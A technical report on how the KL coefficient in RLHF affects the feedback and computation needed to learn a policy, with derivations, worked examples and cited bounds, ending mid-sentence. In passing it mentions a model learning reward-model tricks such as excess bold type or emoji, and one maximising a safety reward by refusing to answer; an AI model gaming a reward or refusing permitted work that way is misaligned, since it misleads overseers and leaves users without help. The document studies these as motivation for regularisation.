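# How the KL coefficient affects the data and computation needed to learn a policy from preference feedback

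## The penalised objective, the feedback and the two costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its main training. People or an automatic checker judge the model's responses, and a training algorithm makes the higher-rated responses more probable. Most versions also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a constant β, the KL coefficient. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

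Researchers usually add the penalty to protect against overfitting. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that human feedback covers a tiny fraction of the possible exchanges, so a model trained for reward alone can learn tricks, such as using too much bold type or too many emoji, that score well with a learned reward model and fail elsewhere. But β also affects how hard the learning problem is. Making β smaller can raise both the number of judgements a learner needs, which grows at most like a power of 1/β, and the amount of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially in 1/β. Almost everything researchers know about these effects comes from theorems about simplified models, most of them proved since 2024, so the definitions matter.

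### Policies and the penalised objective

A policy π gives, for every prompt x, a probability distribution over responses y. A language model is a policy in this sense. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, typically the model as it stands after pre-training or after fine-tuning on example answers. The theory treats a whole response as one action: a prompt arrives from a fixed distribution, the learner picks a response, a reward comes back, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. The name for such a problem is a contextual bandit. Each response has a true average reward r(x,y), which the learner does not know. The learner wants a policy that makes the following quantity large:

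J_β(π) = (expected reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over prompts and over responses drawn from π. If a policy puts all its probability on a response that π_ref gives with probability p, the penalty is β·log(1/p), which is larger for rarer responses but grows only logarithmically in 1/p.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

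π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from π_ref, and it makes the probabilities add to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z, and substitute that into the objective. For a single prompt the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J_β(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

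Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. The regularised suboptimality, J_β(π*) − J_β(π), therefore equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy π from the optimal policy π*. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) uses the same identity for problems with many steps and treats reaching suboptimality ε as equivalent to learning the distribution π* to within ε/β in KL divergence.

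The rest of this report uses a small example with one prompt. The response y* has reward 1 and probability 0.0001 under π_ref, and every other response has reward 0. A policy that always answers y* earns the full reward but incurs a KL penalty of β·log(10,000), or about 9.2β. At β = 0.2, its score is 1 − 1.84 = −0.84, far below the reference policy's score of 0.0001. Suboptimality here always includes the penalty, so a policy can earn more raw reward than π* and still be suboptimal.

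Some papers use β for the KL coefficient, and others, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, use η = 1/β. A bound of η/ε in their notation is 1/(βε) here, and a large η means a weak penalty.

### Features and the linear softmax class

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to judge each one, and nothing so far lets a learner use feedback on one response to predict the reward of another. The standard remedy is to assume that reward is linear in a feature map φ, which turns a prompt and a response into a vector of d numbers: r(x,y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩. Here θ* is an unknown vector, and the brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add". The learner then has to learn only the d numbers in θ*, however many responses exist. In the example, d can be 1, with φ = 1 for y*, φ = 0 for every other response, and θ* = 1.

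Putting a linear reward into the closed form gives a policy of the shape

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β)

with θ = θ*. The set of all such policies, as θ ranges over some allowed set, is the linear softmax class. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, build most of their analysis on it. They assume that π* belongs to the class, a condition with the name policy realisability. As *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, this is equivalent to a form of assumption about the reward. Strictly it makes only reward *differences* linear. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes nothing in π*, because Z(x) absorbs it, and so no feature map has to account for that constant. It is also why the relevant measure of scale is the reward range R_max, the largest possible difference in reward between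 two responses.

Realisability sometimes holds by construction. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the base model's own log-probability as the reward, so the optimal penalised policy is a linear softmax model whenever the base model is one.

The linear class covers a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning of deep networks behaves roughly this way, and they offer the linear case as a starting point for the nonlinear one. Other papers drop linearity and replace d with the log covering number of the reward class. This number measures how many distinct reward functions the learner must tell apart, and for a linear class it is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

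### Scores and comparisons

A learning algorithm can use scores or comparisons as feedback. Scores are natural when a checker can mark a response right or wrong, as with mathematics answers and formal proofs. People can also give scores, as in Nvidia's HelpSteer project, where labellers rate each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. In the theory, a score can be noisy as long as it equals the true reward on average.

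Nearly all of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. This is a logistic function of r₁ − r₂ alone. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. In the example, a judge prefers y* to any other response 73% of the time and is equally likely to prefer either of two other responses. When the difference is large, the judge almost always gives the same answer, so comparisons provide little information about the size of the difference. This is the source of the extra factor exponential in R_max in comparison bounds.

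### Reward queries and sampling queries

Foster and colleagues count reward queries and sampling queries separately. A reward query is one request for feedback, on a single response or, with comparisons, on a pair. A sampling query is one response drawn from a model, whether or not anyone judges it. They use the number of reward queries to measure how much data a method needs, and the number of sampling queries as a proxy for running time, in a framework where the learner can access the space of responses only by sampling from it.

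In the simplest online methods the two counts are equal. Online DPO (an iterative version of direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to the feedback) draws two responses from its current policy, gets feedback on both, refits and repeats. The counts can also differ, and in practical systems they already do, because human judgements cost more than generated text. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, picks two responses for annotation from a larger pool.

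Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, give enough detail to do the count. For each of 64 prompts their online algorithm draws sixteen responses and sends a random two of them for comparison. The other fourteen still have a use: a reward model scores all sixteen, and the highest and lowest go into the policy update. The algorithm then draws sixteen responses for each of 64 fresh prompts and trains on those with the reward model alone. One round therefore takes 2,048 sampling queries and 64 reward queries, a ratio of 32 to 1. (The judge in these experiments was another model, trained on human feedback and answering by the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty was also a different one: it pulled the policy towards a moving average of its own past parameters.)

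The numbers of sampling queries and reward queries can differ by much more. Suppose the learner in the running example can see the features of each response it draws, and scores are noiseless. Almost every response has φ = 0. One score determines the reward of all such responses, and further scores on them carry no information about θ*. The learner can therefore keep drawing without requesting another score until it finds a response with φ = 1, which takes 10,000 draws on average and about 30,000 for 95% confidence. It then requests one more score. The whole problem takes two reward queries and, on average, about 10,000 sampling queries. Noise would require some repeated reward queries but no additional sampling queries.

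### The coverage coefficient

The number of draws a problem needs depends on how often π_ref already gives the responses that π* favours. The coverage coefficient C measures this by the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Someone who already knew the reward but could draw only from π_ref could imitate π* by rejection sampling. They would draw a response, keep it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. With the best choice of acceptance probabilities, each kept response takes at most C draws on average.

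The closed form gives a ratio of exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x) for each response. The ratio increases with the reward, so for each prompt it is largest at a response with the highest reward, y*. This gives two upper bounds on the ratio.

Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β) over responses, so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward for that prompt. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible Z gives C ≤ exp(R_max/β). There is also a second bound. Since π*(y*|x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the ratio at y* cannot exceed 1/π_ref(y*|x). The first bound holds for any reference policy, and the second for any β. With several prompts, the worst one determines C, so a single prompt whose best response π_ref almost never gives is enough to make C large.

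In the example Z = 0.9999 + 0.0001·exp(1/β), and the numbers are these:

| β | exp(1/β) | Coverage coefficient | Probability of y* under π* | Suboptimality of π_ref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 146 | 1.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 6,900 | 69% | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 10,000 | 99.998% | 0.54 |

As β falls to 0.2, the coefficient stays almost equal to its exponential ceiling. By β = 0.05 it has levelled off at 1/0.0001 = 10,000, while the exponential has reached 485 million. The change happens around β = 1/log(10,000), or about 0.109, where 0.0001·exp(1/β) = 1 and the coefficient is 5,000, half its final value. Above that β, the unrewarded responses make up most of Z, so Z stays near 1 and the coefficient grows with its numerator. The rewarded response makes up most of Z at smaller β, so the numerator and denominator grow together.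 Well below the change, π* already gives y* almost every time, so a weaker penalty has little probability left to move.

The ceiling is lower when several responses tie for best. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that, as the penalty vanishes, π* tends to the reference policy restricted to the set of best responses, rather than to one arbitrary best response. The coefficient for that prompt therefore levels off at one over the total reference probability of the set. If y* in the example were one of a hundred equally good paraphrases, each with probability 0.0001, the coefficient would level off at 100 instead of 10,000. This version of the ceiling is more informative for language models, where many wordings of a correct answer may deserve the same reward.

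Foster and colleagues informally describe the coefficient as the number of draws from π_ref before high reward appears by chance. The table shows that this is right at β = 0.05. At β = 0.2 the coefficient is far too low, at 146, because y* still takes 10,000 draws to appear. It takes 146 draws from π_ref to produce one sample from π*, and π* gives y* only 1.5% of the time at this β, so about 68 such samples are needed to get one y*. The coefficient measures how many draws it takes to imitate the optimal penalised policy, which is the same as the number needed to find the best response only once β is small enough.

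Zhao and colleagues use "coverage coefficient" for a different quantity, D, which measures how well the accuracy of a reward estimate on data from π_ref guarantees its accuracy on every other response. For linear rewards and a well-chosen reference policy, D² can be of order d, whatever the value of β. The two coefficients are not interchangeable, so bounds in terms of D have to be interpreted separately.

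The last column of the table shows that, for a target of ε = 0.01, the reference policy is already good enough at β = 0.5 and β = 0.2, so the learner needs no feedback. Liu proves a general version of this result for multi-step problems. With a single response per prompt, Hoeffding's lemma (a standard bound on the average of an exponential of a bounded quantity) implies that the suboptimality of π_ref is at most R_max²/(8β). The learner therefore needs no reward queries whenever β is at least R_max²/(8ε). This bound covers every problem but is very conservative for this one, requiring β ≥ 12.5 when β = 0.2 is enough.

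### What "tight" means

Most results on these costs are upper bounds, which prove that a particular algorithm reaches suboptimality ε with a given number of queries. A better algorithm might need fewer, or a more careful analysis might show that the same algorithm does. Showing that a number of queries is necessary requires a lower bound, which proves that every algorithm needs at least that many on some problem in the class. An upper bound is tight when a lower bound for the same setting matches it up to constant and logarithmic factors.

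Earlier analyses of penalised RLHF borrowed their techniques from unpenalised bandits and gave query counts of order 1/ε², the same as with no penalty. Anyone who took these counts as the number of queries actually needed would have concluded that β has no effect on it. Zhao and colleagues then proved an upper bound of order 1/(βε) for small ε, given a reference policy with good coverage in their sense, and a lower bound with the same dependence on β and ε. The older count was higher because of how the proofs were done, not because the data was needed. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the new bound gives 10,000 queries and the old one gives a million.

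Lower bounds can be loose as well. Ji and colleagues study a problem with S prompts, A responses, no feature map, and n scored responses drawn from π_ref. Under a strong enough penalty, earlier work implied an upper bound on suboptimality of order S²A²C/(βn) and a lower bound of order SC/(βn), a gap of a factor SA². Ji and colleagues lowered the upper bound and raised the lower one, so that both are SAC/(βn) up to logarithms. Authors sometimes call a result near-tight when a small gap remains. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses among K responses over T rounds, and bounds its accumulated suboptimality above by K·log²T/β and below by K·log T/β, a gap of one logarithm.

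Liu proves a lower bound for multi-step problems that holds only when ε is below a limit, which shrinks as β grows. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because under a strong enough penalty the reference policy meets the target with no data. A lower bound for a learner restricted to a fixed set of judged responses also may not hold for a learner that can choose which responses to have judged.

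## Why the penalty makes small reward errors cheap, and when it stops helping

Most algorithms in this literature compute an estimate r̂ of the reward r from feedback, then apply the closed form as if r̂ were correct. The resulting policy π̂ is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β), and the error in the reward estimate is Δ = r̂ − r. The query count of 1/(βε) comes from how β affects the amount by which this error worsens π̂.

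### From reward error to policy error

The suboptimality of any policy is β times its KL divergence from π*. For π̂ this divergence has a simple form, because π̂ and π* start from the same π_ref. Take a single prompt and divide one closed form by the other:

log(π̂(y)/π*(y)) = Δ(y)/β − log(Ẑ/Z)

Here Ẑ is the normalising constant for r̂. Averaging over responses from π̂, which the symbol E_π̂ stands for, and multiplying by β gives

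suboptimality = β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = E_π̂[Δ] − β·log(Ẑ/Z).

Zhao and colleagues use this identity to prove both their upper bound and their lower bound. The identity covers the reward and the penalty together, whereas standard bandit proofs involve only the reward.

A reward error that is the same for every response doesn't affect the policy. If Δ is constant, Ẑ equals Z·exp(Δ/β), so the factor exp(Δ/β) cancels when the policy is normalized. If the error differs between two responses, the difference in their log-probabilities changes by the difference in error divided by β, so a smaller β magnifies the effect.

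### The bound in squared error

To find how the loss grows with the error, move gradually from the true reward to the estimate. For γ between 0 and 1, let π_γ be the optimal policy for the reward r + γΔ, so that π_0 is π* and π_1 is π̂. By the identity above, the loss of π_γ is

L(γ) = γ·E_π_γ[Δ] − β·log(Z_γ/Z).

Now differentiate. The derivative of β·log Z_γ is E_π_γ[Δ], which cancels the same quantity from the first term. What is left is γ times the rate at which E_π_γ[Δ] itself changes. Raising γ moves probability towards the responses that r̂ overrates, and E_π_γ[Δ] rises at a rate of Var_π_γ(Δ)/β, where Var is the variance over responses from π_γ. Therefore

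L′(γ) = (γ/β)·Var_π_γ(Δ).

The slope is zero at γ = 0, so the first small step away from the true reward is almost free. Integrating from 0 to 1, and using the fact that a variance is never larger than the mean square, gives for some γ in between

suboptimality ≤ (1/β)·E_π_γ[Δ²].

Zhao and colleagues prove this inequality for general reward classes. The calculation here gives a slightly better constant, 1/(2β), because the average of γ over the interval is one half.

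Without the penalty, the objective has no such flat spot. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some best policy puts all its probability on a single response. A tiny error in r̂ can then make the learner switch completely to a different response.

The policy π_γ in the bound depends on the true reward, so the learner cannot sample responses from it to check its errors there. This matters little if the error is at most β at every response, because then no response is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely under π_γ as under π̂. Zhao and colleagues reduce the errors to this level with a first batch of queries on responses from π_ref, then draw a second batch from the policy learned so far.

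Another approach is to make all the reward errors have the same sign. Suppose r̂ overestimates every reward. As γ grows, probability moves towards the responses with the largest errors, so the mean squared error under π_γ cannot fall. It is therefore largest at π̂, which the learner can sample from. If r̂ underestimates every reward, probability moves away from the largest errors, so the mean squared error is largest at π*, and data that cover π* well are enough. Ji and colleagues add a margin to their estimates in their study of regret (suboptimality accumulated over time) and subtract one in their study of fixed data. Subtracting a margin is usually called pessimism.

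Adding pessimism can matter a lot when β is small. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse a method that learns multi-step decisions from a fixed dataset, updating its estimates one observed step at a time. Their bound for the plain version grows as 1/ε but includes a factor of exp(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Even with one step, that factor is about 55 at β = 0.5 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.05. Adding pessimism removes this factor from the bound. Both results are upper bounds, so the plain method may do much better than its bound, but a 1/ε rate alone does not show how strongly the bound depends on β.

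### How the older argument loses the fast rate

Fitting a linear reward with d unknown parameters to n scored responses gives a mean squared error of order d/n on responses like those in the data. If the data cover the relevant policy, the bound above makes the suboptimality of order d/(βn), so on the order of d/(βε) scored responses are enough to reach suboptimality ε.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, started from a different decomposition. In the notation used here it is

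suboptimality = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β·KL(π* ‖ π̂).

The first two terms are average reward errors. The older analyses bound them by the typical size of an error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, or √(d/n). Setting that equal to ε gives n of order d/ε², with no β in it. (The exact power of d varies between analyses. Ji and colleagues list the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, which learns from comparisons, at d²/ε².)

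Most proofs in this style drop the negative KL term, which loosens the bound by only a factor of about two. When the errors are small, KL(π* ‖ π̂) is close to KL(π̂ ‖ π*), so the two reward terms add up to roughly twice the suboptimality. Their sum is already quadratic in the error, because π* and π̂ are nearly the same policy and an error that raises one term lowers the other. The fast rate disappears when a proof bounds the two terms separately, because this loses the cancellation. The offline proof by Xiong and colleagues does something similar by using an underestimate for r̂, so that the second term is negative, and then bounding the first term alone.

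### Two responses, two coefficients

Suppose two responses are equally good and π_ref gives each half the time, so π* does too for any β. The learner overestimates the reward of one by 0.1 and underestimates the other's by 0.1. More data then halves both errors.

| β | Error on each response | Probability of the overrated response under π̂ | Suboptimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 59.9% | 0.0098 |
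| 0.5 | 0.05 | 55.0% | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 98.2% | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 88.1% | 0.016 |

At β = 0.5, halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss by a factor of four. The squared-error bound with the constant 1/(2β) gives 0.0100 and 0.0025 for these errors, which is nearly exact. The older argument gives a much looser bound. With errors of 0.1, its two reward terms are 0 and 0.0197, and their sum is about twice the true loss, as expected. The argument then bounds each term by the size of the error, which raises the total to 0.2, about twenty times the true loss.

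At β = 0.05, halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the loss only from 0.030 to 0.016, a factor of 1.8. An error of 0.1 is already twice β, so it moves most of the probability to the overrated response and leaves little for a larger error to move. Because the two responses are equally good, the mistake loses no reward. The whole loss is the KL penalty for favouring one response, which cannot exceed β·log 2, or about 0.035.

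A mistake between responses of different quality can cost more. Let one response be better by a gap g, and let the estimate have the two rewards the wrong way round. The formulas then give

suboptimality = g·tanh(g/(2β)),

where tanh is a function close to its argument for small values and close to 1 for large ones. If g is well below β, the loss is about g²/(2β), because the penalty keeps both the right policy and the wrong one near 50–50. If g is well above β, the loss is about g, as it would be with no penalty. At β = 0.5, halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.0025. At β = 0.005 it cuts the loss from 0.1 to 0.05.

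### The change of regime near ε = β

This second example also shows where the fast rate stops applying. If one of two responses is better by g, a learner needs about 1/g² noisy scores to tell which one it is, so with n scores it can still confuse responses whose gap is about 1/√n. Ji and colleagues use gaps of about this size in their hard problems.

With a weak penalty, such a confusion causes a loss of about 1/√n after n queries, so reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε² queries. With a strong penalty, the loss is about 1/(βn), so reaching ε takes about 1/(βε) queries. The two losses are equal after about 1/β² queries, when both are about β.

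The number of queries needed is therefore on the order of the smaller of 1/(βε), the fast rate, and 1/ε², the slow rate, ignoring dimension and coverage. With β = 0.05 and a target error of ε = 0.2, the slow rate gives 25 queries and the fast rate gives 100, so the slow rate applies. Both give 400 at ε = 0.05, and the fast rate gives fewer for smaller targets. The fast rate has no benefit when the target error is much larger than β.

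Constants can shift the change away from exactly ε = β, but lower bounds by Zhao and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues confirm that no algorithm can avoid it. The change also appears in simulations by Ji and colleagues, who ran their algorithm for a million rounds on problems with four responses, with β at 0.2, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and zero. With no penalty, the worst accumulated suboptimality grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. With a positive β, the growth slowed over time, and it slowed more for larger β. In their theory, the change comes at about 4/β² rounds for this problem, which is about 100 rounds at β = 0.2 and about a million, the full length of the experiment, at β = 0.002.

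### A different coefficient is a different problem

Raising β makes 1/(βε) smaller, but it also changes the policy that the learner has to find, because β is part of the objective. In the earlier example of the rare response y*, the learner needs no feedback at β = 0.5 to come within ε = 0.01 of the optimum, but the best penalised policy there almost never gives y*. At β = 0.05 the learner has to find a policy that almost always gives y*, which is much harder and much more useful. Because the learner is solving a different problem at each value of β, comparing the data and computation needed requires some common measure of success.

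Ji and colleagues similarly point out that, under a strong penalty, an algorithm can have very low penalised regret without having the best possible regret on plain reward.

Plain reward, meaning the expected reward J(π) with no penalty subtracted, is the obvious common measure. Foster and colleagues argue that low regularised suboptimality ensures near-optimal reward, and the definition of J_β shows how near. Let π_c be any policy to compare against. Since π* maximises J_β, a policy π̂ with suboptimality at most ε satisfies

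J_β(π̂) ≥ J_β(π*) − ε ≥ J_β(π_c) − ε.

The penalty on π̂ is never negative, so J(π̂) is at least J_β(π̂). Writing out J_β(π_c) then gives

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_c) − β·KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) − ε.

The learned policy's reward can fall short of π_c's by as much as ε plus the penalty on π_c. More data reduces ε but not the penalty. In the rare-response example, if π_c always answers y*, its reward is 1 and its penalty is about 9.2β. At β = 0.1 the inequality guarantees a reward of only 0.08 − ε, although the best penalised policy gets 0.69. At β = 0.05 it guarantees 0.54 − ε, and the best penalised policy gets 0.99998. The guarantee can therefore be very conservative, but at β = 0.1 even the best penalised policy misses y* in 31% of its answers, and no amount of feedback can remove that loss while β is fixed.

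To get close to π_c in plain reward, the learner has to lower β along with ε. Suppose π_c never gives a response more than C times as often as π_ref does. Then its divergence from π_ref is at most log C, and setting β = ε/log C makes the total shortfall at most 2ε. Putting this β into the fast-rate count gives

1/(βε) = (log C)/ε².

The number of queries again scales as 1/ε², with an extra factor of log C. Splitting the shortfall equally between the two terms is best, because it maximizes the product βε for a fixed total. In the example, a total shortfall of 0.02 means ε = 0.01 and β ≈ 0.0011. The fast formula gives about 92,000 queries and the slow one 10,000. The target ε is about nine times β, so the problem is in the slow regime.

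The fast rate therefore gives no improvement over 1/ε² for a learner who cares only about unpenalised reward. Ji and colleagues likewise note that earlier work on KL-penalised methods, which judged them by unpenalised reward, remained at the statistical lower bound of order 1/ε².

The value of the fast rate depends on why the penalty is there. Xiong and colleagues argue that it belongs in the goal, because a policy that only maximises reward gives up diversity and fidelity to the original model. Their example is a model that maximises a safety reward by refusing to answer. If closeness to π_ref is worth β per unit of divergence for its own sake, then J_β is the right score and the reduction in queries is real. Foster and colleagues' treatment of β as a fixed, though possibly small, feature of the problem is compatible with this view. For someone who adds the penalty only to stop a model exploiting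 a flawed reward estimate, the better score is reward under the true r without the penalty, and the query bounds don't guarantee that fewer queries are enough to do well on it.

### Coefficients in language-model training

Some prominent reasoning models of 2025 used a very weak penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for its R1-Zero model, with the latest policy replacing the reference policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Magistral* (Mistral AI, 2025) removed the penalty altogether. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then at β = 0.001 the fast rate applies only to errors below about a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. Most practical targets are coarser, so the slow rate applies. DeepSeek's method also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. This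 deviation is at most about a half for rewards of 0 and 1, so the coefficient is even smaller in units of the original reward. At β = 0 the fast-rate formula is infinite and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit with a 1/ε² rate. The theorems also assume a fixed reference policy and a learner that can compute the best penalised policy for its estimated reward. They do not cover a training run that stays near its starting model because it takes few or small steps.

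## Queries needed when data come from fixed policies

The fast rate of 1/(βε) depends on having data about the responses that π* favours. A learner that can sample only from the reference policy may see very few of these responses, and then it needs more scores than the fast rate implies. Changing the sampling policy once greatly reduces the number of extra scores needed.

### Two batches of scores

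Zhao and colleagues analyse a method that samples in two rounds:

1. Draw m prompts, sample one response to each from π_ref, and request a score for every response.
2. Fit a reward function r̂₀ to the scores by least squares, and form the policy π̂₀ ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂₀/β).
3. Draw n new prompts, sample one response to each from π̂₀, and request a score for every response.
4. Fit a second reward function r̂ to all m + n scores, and output π̂ ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β).

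The method has no rule for seeking out uncertain responses. The analysis assumes that the learner can compute the policies in steps 2 and 4, which may take a lot of computation but no reward queries. If rewards have a constant scale, the output has suboptimality of order ε when

m is of order (D²/β²)·log N, and n is of order (1/(βε))·log N,

where log N is the log covering number of the reward class.

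D² measures how well π_ref covers the class of reward functions. It is the smallest number such that, for any two functions in the class, their squared difference at any prompt and response is at most D² times their mean squared difference on responses from π_ref. When D² is small, two functions that agree on typical data from π_ref cannot differ much anywhere.

For linear rewards, D² is the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over responses from π_ref. The average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ under π_ref is d, so D² is at least d, but it can be far larger. In the running example, d is 1 but D² is 10,000, because φ is nonzero for only one response in 10,000.

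### Why coverage enters by addition

The first batch only has to make the reward estimate accurate to within β. Least squares on m scores gives a mean squared error of order (log N)/m on responses from π_ref, so the squared error at any one response is at most of order D²(log N)/m. Setting this bound equal to β² gives m of order D²(log N)/β². The final estimate r̂ is also within β of the true reward everywhere, because its fit includes the first batch.

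With errors this small, the policy π_γ in the previous section's squared-error bound stays close to π̂₀, which the learner can sample from. No response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under π_γ as under π̂₀, so using data from π̂₀ instead of π_γ increases the error bound by at most a constant factor. The second batch reduces the mean squared error under π̂₀ to order log N/n, so the suboptimality is of order log N/(βn). Setting this equal to ε gives n of order log N/(βε), without a factor of D².

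The running example shows this at β = 0.1, where D²/β² is a million. A million draws from π_ref contain y* about 100 times. If each score has noise of size 1, the average of 100 scores has an error of about 0.1, which equals β. With an error of up to that size, π̂₀ answers y* between 45% and 86% of the time, compared with 69% for π*. Another 1,000 draws, now from π̂₀, then produce several hundred more scores for y*.

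Both batches can be small when coverage is better. At β = 0.1, D² = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is 1,000 before multiplying by constants and log N. The last column below shows the number of queries needed if coverage multiplied the fast rate instead.

| β | ε | First batch, D²/β² | Second batch, 1/(βε) | D²/(βε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
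| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the target ε enlarges only the second batch. Reducing β enlarges both, but the first grows faster. The first batch is larger than the second whenever ε is above β/D².

The omitted factors are large. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof requires a first batch of 128·(D²/β²)·log(2N/δ) scores, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ten linear parameters and the numbers in the first row, the logarithm is roughly 100, so the guarantee needs about 13 million scores. These constants come from a worst-case proof, so a real run might need far fewer.

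Zhao and colleagues also give a version that replaces D² with an upper bound on the probability ratio π/π_ref among policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. In this version, the coverage term multiplies 1/(βε), and they leave open whether it could be additive instead.

The experiments used synthetic problems with five responses per prompt and ten-dimensional features, with each trial repeated ten times. With comparison feedback, two equal batches gave much lower suboptimality than the same number of responses from π_ref alone, and changing β strongly affected the number of samples needed. These results are shown in plots, without a table of values. The reference policy chose uniformly among the five responses. For scores, that makes D² equal to the number of unknown parameters, 50, which is the best possible coverage. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how the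 first batch behaves when good responses are rare.

### How many scores any algorithm needs

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any ε below 1/256, any β below 1/4 and any algorithm, there is a problem that requires at least on the order of

min{log N/(βε), log N/ε²}

scores. (The same form holds for comparisons.)

Their hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two responses each. Scores are 0 or 1. The better response scores 1 with probability 1/2 + c, and the other with probability 1/2. A separate coin flip for each prompt decides which response is better, so feedback on one prompt carries no information about the rest. There are 2^M possible reward functions, which makes log N about M. (The written proof equates N itself with M, but the theorem needs the logarithm.)

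After T queries the learner has seen each prompt about T/M times, and it takes about 1/c² scores to detect a gap of c. With far fewer than M/c² queries in total, it will get a constant fraction of the prompts wrong. The proof then picks the gap that makes these mistakes cost ε. The cost of a mistake depends on the penalty in the same way as in the earlier example of two responses with unequal rewards:

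- If ε is below β/64, a mistake costs about c²/β. The proof sets c = 8√(βε), and M/c² is then of order M/(βε).
- If ε is larger, a mistake costs about c. The proof sets c = 64ε, and M/c² is of order M/ε².

The conditions on ε and β keep c below 1/4 in both cases. They also exclude the earlier example with ε = 0.01, since 0.01 is larger than 1/256 (about 0.004).

The lower bound is useful for showing how the number of scores scales, but much less useful for estimating the number itself. In the strong-penalty case, the proof gives M/(2048βε), or about five scores per prompt at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The scaling matches the two-stage upper bound only when the second batch dominates, which requires ε below β/D². For ε between β/D² and β, the upper bound is larger by a factor of up to D².

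### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often the learner has scored responses from π_ref and cannot collect more. Fitting a reward and applying the closed form still works, but the best bound for this plain approach is D²·log N/(βε). The bound now includes a coverage factor, D², which depends on every response, including those a good policy would never give.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a common one that π_ref gives with probability 0.9999 and a rare one with probability 0.0001. Scores are 0 or 1, with averages of 0.5 for the common response and 0.25 for the rare one. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost never gives the rare response. A dataset of 10,000 draws from π_ref contains the rare response about once, and that one score has a 25% chance of being 1. If it is 1, a learner that uses it as the reward estimate will give the rare response 69% of the time, which results in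 a suboptimality of 0.46.

Pessimism prevents this mistake because it subtracts a larger margin where there are fewer data. Ji and colleagues use a margin of √(4·log(2SA/δ)/k) for a response with k scores, where S is the number of prompts and A is the number of responses per prompt. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.2 for the rare response and 0.04 for the common one. The adjusted estimates are −3.2 and 0.46, respectively, so the learner favors the common response.

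Qingyue Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that pessimism also gives the fast rate. Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares and computes D²(x,y), the same ratio as D² but for one prompt and response. It then subtracts D(x,y) times a confidence radius of order √(log N/n) from the fitted reward and puts the result into the closed form.

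With high probability the adjusted estimate is below the true reward everywhere. As the previous section explained, the mean squared error along the path from π* to π̂ is then largest at π*. The suboptimality is therefore at most the mean squared error under π* divided by β, and a query count of order

D²_π*·log N/(βε)

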